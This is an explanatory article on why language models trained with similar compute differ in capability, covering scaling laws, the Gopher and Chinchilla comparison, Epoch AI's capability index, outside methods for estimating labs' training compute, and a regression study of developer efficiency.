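# Equal training compute, unequal models: why AI labs get different capability from the same compute

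## What is training compute, and why expect equal compute to give equal capability?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. It is the most common input to forecasts of AI capability, because models trained with more compute have generally been better. Yet two labs can train language models with similar amounts of compute, and one model can be clearly better than the other. The expectation that equal compute should give equal capability comes from research on scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, the amount of data it is trained on and its training compute.

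### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. Frontier training runs use about 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP.

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of data through small adjustments to its parameters after each batch of errors. The result is called the base model. Post-training is all later training, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results.

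A short rule gives the compute of a pretraining run:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of these process the token, as the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The rule goes back to Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and ignores some smaller items, such as the work of comparing tokens with one another. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations item by item for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

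Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This covers pretraining only. For most closed models, neither N nor D is public, so outsiders have to estimate compute with other methods, which have larger errors.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The model does no arithmetic with the blocks that a token skips, so N must count only the active parameters, the ones the model uses for each token. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, according to a post by the research organisation Epoch AI reproduced in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Using the full trillion in the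 formula would overstate the training compute by a factor of about 31.

### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how a model's loss falls as its developer adds parameters, data or compute. Loss here means held-out loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the average error of the model's next-token predictions on text kept out of training. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss falls with model size in a regular way over many orders of magnitude. Based on their runs, they recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

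Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested this recommendation with over 400 models of 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they trained models of many sizes, each with the same compute budget. At a fixed budget, a larger model trains on fewer tokens. Loss is therefore lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models can't make full use of their data and larger models have too little data. They did this for nine budgets and tracked how the size with the lowest loss changed.

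Another of their methods fits all the runs with one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. The researchers fit the constants E, A, B, α and β to the runs. The best split of a budget C between parameters and tokens minimises L while keeping 6ND equal to C. The minimum lies where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, that is, where one percent more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as one percent more tokens. The best N therefore grows in proportion to C^a, with a = β/(α + β), and the best D in proportion to C^b, with b = α/(α + β).

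If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half. Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods gave values for a of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, while Kaplan and colleagues found 0.73. With both exponents near one half, ten times the compute calls for roughly three times the parameters and three times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two recommendations by training a model of each recommended size with 10^21 FLOP. Their model with 2.8 billion parameters finished with a lower loss than the one with 4.7 billion, the size favoured by Kaplan and colleagues' rule.

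Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to how the older experiments set the learning rate, the size of each adjustment. Developers lower the learning rate over the course of a run, and the final loss is best when that schedule matches the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and read off losses partway through. Loss partway through a long run is higher than it would be in a run planned to stop at that point, so shorter training looked less effective than it is. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

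The newer rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. A smaller model is cheaper to run, and *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) remarks that many developers of open models accept somewhat less efficient use of training compute in exchange for that saving. Even Llama 3.1 405B had about 39 tokens per parameter. So two labs with identical methods might get different loss from the same training compute because one of them chose a smaller model to save on running costs.

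For a single method, the lowest loss a developer can reach is a function of the compute budget. If all labs used the same method and split their budgets the same way, equal compute would give equal loss and, to the extent that lower loss brings better performance, roughly equal capability. But the constants in the formula depend on the model design, training recipe and mix of data. Hoffmann and colleagues found the same rule for splitting a budget when they repeated the analysis on a web-text dataset and on computer code. A developer can use that rule to decide how to spend a budget with a given recipe, but not to compare the recipe with someone else's. Scaling laws therefore don't imply that different labs will get equal results from equal compute.

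### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind provided the first clear demonstration within a single company that equal compute can give unequal capability. Its December 2021 model, Gopher, was typical of the time in being very large and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the same compute would produce a more capable model if it were used to train one about a quarter of the size on over four times the data, and they trained Chinchilla to test this.

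| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Compute by the 6ND rule | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |

Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and on all but four of the BIG-bench tasks. It also predicted text better in every part of The Pile, a standard collection of test texts. Hoffmann and colleagues give that result less weight because Chinchilla's training data was more than four times as large, and so more likely to include the test passages.

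The two budgets are only approximately equal. The 6ND rule puts Chinchilla's about 17 percent higher, while DeepMind's own figures for Gopher are 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP in one count and 6.3 × 10^23 in a more complete one. The models also differed in more than how they split compute between parameters and data. Chinchilla had a slightly different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), different proportions of the same data sources, a newer optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a more precise stored copy of those parameters. In a side experiment with a 680-million-parameter model, the optimiser and the precise copy alone gave a clearly lower loss. Some of Chinchilla's advantage must therefore come from these other changes, but the exact share is unknown because DeepMind trained each large model only once. That share hardly matters for the question of equal compute,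 since one lab, using the same data sources and about the same number of operations, still got two models some 8 to 11 points apart on broad tests.

A comparison across companies gives a similar result. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. That took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly one and a half times Chinchilla's compute. Chinchilla still scored higher on all but one of the common-sense tests for which Hoffmann and colleagues had scores from both models, mostly by a few points or less.

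### Compute multipliers and effective compute

A compute multiplier expresses such differences in terms of compute. It is the factor by which a technique, or a lab's whole set of techniques, reduces the compute needed for a given result. Suppose a baseline method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a better method needs 2.5 × 10^24. The better method has a multiplier of 4. Effective compute is training compute times the multiplier, relative to that baseline. If the lab with the better method uses the full 10^25 FLOP, its effective compute is 4 × 10^25, and it should get the model that the baseline method would have produced with four times the compute. Two labs with equal training compute can therefore differ a good deal in effective compute.

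*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies this to the change from the scaling rule of Kaplan and colleagues to the newer rule of Hoffmann and colleagues. It takes the lowest loss that a budget can reach under the older rule, then finds the smaller budget that reaches the same loss under the newer one. The ratio of the two budgets is 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and 4 for one the size of PaLM (Google, 2022). The ratio increases with scale because the two rules' recommended splits move further apart as the budget grows. A multiplier is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline and scale. It also depends on which result is being matched, since a technique may save a lot of compute for one benchmark and little for held-out loss.

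### Measuring capability with one number

Held-out loss is a poor measure for comparing models from different labs because it depends on the tokenizer and the test text, and developers of closed models rarely publish it. Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) are the usual substitute, but labs report different ones, and older ones become too easy. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying statistical method, which puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. The method resembles item response theory, which testing bodies developed to compare students who sat different exams.

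Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the capability of the model (its ECI, and no relation to the C for compute above), D_b the difficulty of the benchmark and α_b its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty in Epoch AI's example, 145.4. A model has to gain about 13 points to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI and about 35 points to do so on WeirdML, which has a flatter curve. Given enough overlap in which models took which benchmarks, the fit can recover all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

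Epoch AI fits ECI using only benchmark scores. It assumes nothing about how capability relates to compute, release date or developer, so comparing ECI with training compute is not circular. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent after normalisation.

The index's scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150. It reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

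A single score also hides differences between skills. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, according to the summary on *Alexander Barry*, Epoch AI's page on the work of the statistician in charge of the index. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index overstates the capability of those models relative to closed ones.

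Before the method changed in November 2026, Epoch AI published 90 percent intervals for its scores, which were wide for older models. Llama 3.1 405B scored 127.7 (114.7 to 131.0), Chinchilla 111.0 (89.9 to 116.4) and Gopher 104.0 (82.3 to 109.5). Recent frontier models had narrower intervals. In the September 2026 table, OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7). Scores also move a little as new results come in, because the fit covers all models at once.

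Benchmarks that are far too easy or too hard for a model add little precision to the estimate of its capability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a simplified model of the index. A score of 50 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, would place a model at 161.6 points with an uncertainty of 0.75. A score of 95 percent would place it at 176 with an uncertainty of 4, because the curve is flat near the top and a wide range of capabilities produces nearly the same score there.

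The intervals for Gopher and Chinchilla overlap for nearly three quarters of their length, although Chinchilla is clearly ahead on the tests both models took. Comparing each model's own interval is a poor guide to whether one model is better than another, because the two scores can share the same error. If the fit's difficulty estimate is wrong for an old benchmark that both models took, both scores shift in the same direction and the gap between them changes much less.

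Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry addressed this in their revision of November 4, 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, the new Bayesian model gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparison of AI models. A Bayesian fit produces thousands of complete sets of values, each with a capability for every AI model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. Sets that agree better with the observed scores appear more often. The published ECI is a model's average capability over all the sets, and the 90 percent interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. To compare two models, one can calculate the share of sets in which the first has the higher capability, and errors that affect both models largely cancel. The fit also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so erratic benchmarks have less influence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 remain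 fixed at 130 and 150 and have no interval, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

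## How do outsiders know how much compute a lab used?

Anyone with access to a model can test its capability, but nobody outside the lab can measure its training compute. Most developers of closed models keep the figure secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders estimate it from the size of the model, the chips the lab had, the cost of the training run or, if they have none of these, the model's benchmark scores. These methods differ a good deal in accuracy, and estimates based on benchmark scores can't be used to compare how efficiently labs train.

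### Counting from the model or from the chips

The simplest method is the 6ND rule, which estimates training compute in FLOP by multiplying six by the number of active parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). If the developer trains on a dataset twice, its tokens count twice. Epoch AI uses this method when developers publish both numbers, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B and NVIDIA did for Nemotron-4 340B (1.8 × 10^25 FLOP).

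The second method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ n × t × p × u

Here n is the number of chips, t the length of the run in seconds, p the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and u the utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieves. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) can serve as an example. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in a publication on AI policy, leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. With 95 days (8.2 million seconds) and a utilisation of one third, the total is

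25,000 × (8.2 × 10^6) × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI also estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 from hardware and training time. The inputs are uncertain, and so is the result: the total would be 1.5 × 10^25 with 20,000 chips running for 90 days at 30 percent utilisation, and 2.7 × 10^25 with 25,000 chips running for 100 days at 40 percent. Labs usually keep utilisation secret, but it doesn't vary much. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* puts the variation among large training runs at less than a factor of two over six years.

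For newer models, the number of chips is often a guess as well. A calculation on the LessWrong page *my picture of the present in ai* puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP. It starts from the 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing power that each leading company had in late 2025 and assumes that 300 megawatts of this, or about 200,000 H100 chips, went to one run. Each H100 can do 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so three months at 40 percent utilisation gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. This is how much compute the company could have used, and the actual run may have been much smaller.

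### Working back from cost or price

If the cost of a run is known, an outsider can divide it by the hourly price of one chip and put the resulting chip-hours into the hardware formula. Suppose a run cost $30 million and an H100 cost $2 an hour. That buys 15 million chip-hours, which at 10^15 16-bit operations per second and 40 percent utilisation is about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI used a similar calculation to estimate 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, based on the known training cost and the rental prices of the cloud provider Scaleway. The main weaknesses are that companies state costs vaguely and that a lab with its own chips or a bulk discount doesn't pay the public price.

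The price that customers pay for using a model is weaker evidence. The cost of running a model depends largely on its active parameters, so an outsider can guess the size from the price per token, the lab's profit margin and how efficiently its chips serve customers. The number of training tokens then needs another assumption, usually a fixed ratio r of tokens to parameters. With D = rN, the 6ND rule becomes

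C ≈ 6rN²

Any error in the size is therefore squared. If the guess at the size is 1.5 times too high, the compute estimate is 2.25 times too high.

### Imputing compute from benchmark scores

When developers publish too little for any of these methods, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median. Training methods improve over time, so Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It doesn't use this procedure for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which also use a lot of compute when answering.

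To check the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

Epoch AI's list of large models, which dates from around mid-2025, has 33 entries with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more. Each has one of three precision classes:

| Class | Typical evidence | Examples |
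|---|---|---|
| High-precision | The developer's own figure; parameters and tokens; well-documented hardware and training time | Inflection-2, 1.0 × 10^25; Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25; Grok-2, 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Low-precision | Partly known hardware; cost; benchmark scores | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25; Mistral Large, 1.1 × 10^25; Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Speculative | Comparison with related models; the lab's total hardware; general performance | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26; GPT-4.1 and o1, no figure |

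Epoch AI also gives a range for some entries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the Low-precision class, has a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, about a factor of three on either side of the central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25. Claude Opus 4 has a narrower range, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, even though it is in the Speculative class. The classes therefore indicate the kind of evidence better than the size of the error. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes are under 10^25, though it can't confidently rule out that they are over it.

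### Why some estimates can't test the link between compute and capability

An imputed figure assumes that the lab gets about as much capability from its compute as the labs behind the reference models. If the lab is more efficient, with a compute multiplier of m relative to them, a model it trains with compute C will score like a reference model trained with mC, and the imputed figure will be about mC. This figure wrongly attributes the effect of the lab's better methods to extra compute, so comparing the model's capability with it will make the lab's efficiency look ordinary, whatever the value of m.

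Epoch AI's own check includes a likely case of this. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V2 with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from benchmark scores was 4.6 × 10^24. If DeepSeek had kept the model's details secret, it would have appeared to have ordinary methods and nearly five times the compute. Random error may account for part of the difference. The estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was too low, at 2.6 × 10^25 against a true 3.8 × 10^25, and would have made Meta look more efficient than it was.

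The training compute figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are imputed, so the models' positions on a chart of capability against compute can't show whether Google, OpenAI or Anthropic trains more efficiently. Claude 3 Opus is a partial exception, because Epoch AI says its training compute is known to be similar to GPT-4's.

The list also relies on performance in less obvious ways. GPT-4.1 has no compute figure, but Epoch AI puts it above 10^25 FLOP because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and because OpenAI had more hardware by then. The first reason is weak, since GPT-5 is also more capable than GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI believes GPT-5 used less pretraining compute, as Transformer reports. Inflection-2.5's developer reported using 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead entered 1.0 × 10^25, the figure for Inflection-2,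 reasoning that the newer model performed better and so must have used at least as much.

Even Epoch AI's choice of which models to list depends partly on performance. For the companies with the most hardware, it checked all recent releases. It found models from lesser-known labs mainly through leaderboards, looking for scores at least as high as those of weaker models known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP. A small lab that used 10^25 FLOP to train a poor model could easily be missing, and the list would then understate how much labs differ in the capability they get from the same compute.

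Epoch AI declined to impute a compute figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out later than the reference models, and improved methods would have made its compute look higher than it was. The imputed figures are reasonable for Epoch AI's purpose of finding models likely to exceed 10^25 FLOP, but they can't show how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

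Anthropic has released several partial figures for its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train" and that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training it. In March 2025, the software developer Willison (2025) quoted a writer whom Anthropic had contacted about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company told the writer that the model was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI based its range for the model on such comments.

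Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, made a broader statement on December 4, 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that many used considerably less. He also published the company's pretraining losses, in response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that labs use such losses to pace the development of AI. He argued that better algorithms had made total training compute a much poorer guide to capability than pretraining loss, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

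Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same point on X that day and wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. His statement covers "most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning.

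The statement doesn't name any models. Since it covers only "most" of the 2026 releases, the largest ones could have used more than 10^26. It doesn't apply to models from 2025 or to the three unreleased models in Kaplan's charts. It also sets no lower limit, so "considerably less" might mean 5 × 10^25 or 10^25.

Vladimir Nesov, who often publishes compute estimates on LessWrong, tried to work out which models the statement covers. In his reply to backslashN, he guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below 10^26 and that Opus 5 may be too. Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's larger models, could be above it, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He infers this from other evidence. The statement doesn't cover Opus 4.5 in any case, because that model came out in November 2025. The estimate of about 10^27 for Mythos could still be right.

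No outside party has confirmed Anthropic's figure, and the company has a policy interest in it because it wants lawmakers to lower the compute threshold at which rules for large developers apply. But according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage and that the lower threshold might affect it more than most other developers. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but doesn't know their figures, so that claim is much less certain than the one about its own compute.

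### How one estimate changed

Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic pretrained the Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. He now thinks the compute was about a quarter of that. These are the assumptions he changed, with the total that the 6ND rule gives for each set:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
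| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 0.6 to 0.7 | about 0.4 |
| Training hardware | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Compute by the 6ND rule | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

Nesov had chosen 8-bit arithmetic partly because of NVIDIA's plans for its next chip, Rubin. On older chips, 8-bit operations run about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but on Rubin they run 4.4 times as fast, which suggested that labs were moving to 8-bit training.

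A smaller model was the simplest way to explain the lower compute. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a model of half the size needs a quarter of the compute. But it is cheaper to run, so Anthropic's profit margins would have to be higher than Nesov believes, unless Anthropic's chips served customers at a utilisation of only about 0.3. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov settled on a combination of smaller changes. Going from 650 to 450 billion parameters cuts compute by a factor of about 2.1, and halving the number of tokens per parameter cuts it by another factor of 2. The number of chips only halves, because an H100 takes twice as long for a 16-bit operation as for an 8-bit one.

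The new values are consistent with Anthropic's statement, but so are many others. For example, 400 billion active parameters and 80 tokens per parameter would give 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly the same total. The disclosure showed that at least one of Nesov's assumptions was probably wrong, but not which one. His original estimate seems to have been about four times too high, even though he reasoned in detail about chips, prices and margins. The new figure falls within Epoch AI's range for the first Opus 4, from May 2025, while the old one was above it.

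The correction also changed Nesov's forecast for 2027. He had expected a frontier model that year to need about 6 × 10^27 8-bit FLOP for its initial pretraining. He now expects about 1.5 × 10^27 16-bit FLOP for the run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027.

### What equal figures can hide

Two models can have the same training compute in a table even if one was trained with 8-bit numbers and the other with 16-bit numbers, because an operation counts as one FLOP either way. On H100s at the same utilisation, a run of 10^26 8-bit FLOP takes half as much chip time as one of 10^26 16-bit FLOP. Two labs that train on the same chips for the same number of days could therefore differ by a factor of two in FLOP. The lab using 8-bit numbers doesn't necessarily gain twice as much from training, since calculations with fewer bits are less precise.

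Some figures cover only pretraining, like the one for Llama 3.1 405B, while Anthropic's limit of 10^26 includes post-training. The compute used for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate from outside. The model first generates attempts, which takes about two operations per active parameter per token. The developer then trains it on some or all of them, which takes about six operations per active parameter per token. An outsider would need to know how many tokens the model generated and how many of them the lab trained it on, and labs rarely publish either number.

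A developer may also use continued pretraining, which means training an existing base model on more data instead of starting again. If the old base took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the new stage took 2 × 10^25, the new model's total is 7 × 10^25, but a figure for the latest run would include only 2 × 10^25. Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic do this, judging by their published losses. He suspects, for instance, that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training.

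In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, its teacher. A model might take 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train this way from a teacher that took 3 × 10^26, so including the teacher makes the total seven times as large. Counting all of the teacher's compute would overstate the model's compute if the lab also sells the teacher or uses it to train several other models, but a lab without such a teacher couldn't get the same result from 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Nesov raises the possibility that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the base model of Mythos 5. Amodei's statement about Claude 3.5 Sonnet rules out a larger teacher for that model, which makes its compute easier to interpret. Reports of Anthropic's 2026 statement mention post-training but don't specify how the company counts older base models or teachers.

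### How large a difference has to be

The ratio of two estimates is less certain than either estimate alone. If each could be wrong by a factor of f in either direction, and the errors are independent, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of about f^√2. Errors that both estimates share, such as the same wrong guess about utilisation, partly cancel.

If both labs have published parameters and tokens, a ratio above about 1.5 between their compute figures is probably real. Even the totals for Gopher differ by a factor of about 1.3, depending on what they include. If both estimates are based on reasonably well-known hardware, a sensible minimum ratio is 2. Estimates based on vague statements about cost can be wrong by a factor of three, as in Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the ratio should be at least 3 if one estimate is this uncertain and at least about 5 if both are. These minimums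 apply only if the figures count the same things. A compute figure imputed from benchmark scores is not evidence of a difference in efficiency, however large the ratio.

An upper limit such as Anthropic's can still be enough to compare two labs. If Anthropic trained a model with less than 10^26 FLOP, and a competitor is known to have used several times 10^26 FLOP for a model that is no better, then Anthropic's method was more efficient, even if its exact compute is unknown.

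The same reasoning applies to similar estimates. Training compute is estimated at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.4 × 10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Sonnet's true figure could be as high as 1.0 × 10^26, about 2.6 times Llama's. A higher score for Sonnet is therefore evidence of better methods only if Meta, using its own methods, would have needed more than about 2.6 times Llama's compute to match that score.

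## How much do labs differ across hundreds of models?

A comparison of two models fails if either compute figure is badly wrong. Across hundreds of models, random errors partly cancel, and a regression can separate the effects of compute, release date and developer. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) ran such a regression on 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* The three MIT researchers define "secret sauce" as a developer's lasting ability to get better performance from the same compute. They conclude that some developers have a lot of it, but that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The first finding depends heavily on small models. The second doesn't measure the gap between rival labs, and it relies on a compute figure for GPT-4.5 that is almost certainly far too high.

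### The regression

The study measures capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with up to ten answer options per question. The researchers adjust the scores for guessing, so that random answers would score about zero. Most scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that the company Hugging Face ran until March 2025. The researchers added closed models from other collections and calculated compute with the 6ND rule. Their equation for model i, from developer j in period t, is

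Y_i = β_0 + β_c log10(c_i) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

Y_i is the log-odds of the model's score y, or ln(y / (1 − y)). A score of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and a score of 80 percent has log-odds of 1.39. Scores follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and log-odds turn that curve into a straight line. The other terms are:

- β_c log10(c_i), the effect of scale, where c_i is the training compute and β_c is the gain in log-odds from ten times the compute.
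- δ_t, the effect of the release period, which is the same for all developers and stands for shared algorithmic progress. The periods run to September 2023, to June 2024 and to March 2025, and the first is the baseline.
- ν_j, the effect of the developer, which is constant over the whole sample. Ten large developers each have their own value, and small developers are the baseline.
- ε_i, the residual, which is whatever the other terms leave unexplained about a particular model.

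Any of the last three effects can be expressed as a compute multiplier. Multiplying compute by M adds β_c log10(M) to the log-odds, so an effect of size δ is worth

M = 10^(δ/β_c)

times the compute.

### What the regression shows

The estimate for β_c is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50 to 69 percent. Because of shared progress, a developer in the first period needed 7.5 times as much compute to reach a given score as one in the last. All of this gain occurred by the second period, which has an estimated effect of 0.70, compared with 0.69 for the third.

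After accounting for developer and period, the residuals are still large. Among the ten main developers' models, the one at the 90th percentile gets as much from its compute as the one at the 10th percentile would get from 41 times as much. Much of the variation is therefore between models from the same lab. But the residuals include errors in the compute figures and differences in fine-tuning. The 809 models also come from fewer than 809 pretraining runs, since 770 of the leaderboard's entries are built on only 211 base models. A fine-tuned version generally has the same compute figure as its base.

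Mertens and colleagues also use a Shapley decomposition to divide the explained variation among scale, period and developer. They add the three groups of variables to a regression in each of the six possible orders and record how much each group raises R², the share of the variation in log-odds that the regression explains. Each group's share is its average increase in R² across the six orders. Averaging avoids favouring whichever group comes first, which matters because large developers also tend to use more compute.

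Scale accounts for 32 percent of the variation in capability across all 809 models and 45 percent among the 122 from major developers, far less than it would if compute alone determined capability. Depending on the sample, developer effects account for 14 to 34 percent and shared progress for only 3 to 10 percent. These factors leave 47 percent of the variation unexplained across all models and 36 percent among those from major developers.

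The researchers repeated the analysis for 785 models on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition math problems. On this benchmark, shared progress is worth a factor of 11, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile of residuals is 186, up from 41 in the original analysis. They suggest that some developers specifically targeted mathematics. A lab's compute multiplier on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its multiplier on another.

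### Developer factors

The table gives the developer factors for the full sample, with rough 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The last column comes from the researchers' separate regression on the 61 major-developer models with above-median compute. Its values are relative to Meta, the lowest of the nine developers.

| Developer | Factor relative to small developers | Rough 95% interval | Larger models only, relative to Meta |
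|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41 to 92 | not given |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37 to 99 | 9.5 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9 to 57 | 4.2 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2 to 950 | 52 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2 to 380 | 18 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 2 to 22 | 1.3 |
| Google | 6 | 2 to 19 | 7.9 |
| Meta | 5 | 1 to 23 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 | 7.4 |

The factors for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are not statistically distinguishable from 1. For the first three, the intervals are so wide that the estimates are almost uninformative. Small developers have hardly any models as large as theirs, so the comparison depends on extrapolating the trend from small models over several orders of magnitude.

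The ranking also changes with model size. Microsoft is about six times as efficient as OpenAI in the full sample, but OpenAI is about three times as efficient as Microsoft among the larger models. The study is therefore good evidence that developers differ in efficiency, but weak evidence about which frontier lab is most efficient.

### Converting a score gap into compute

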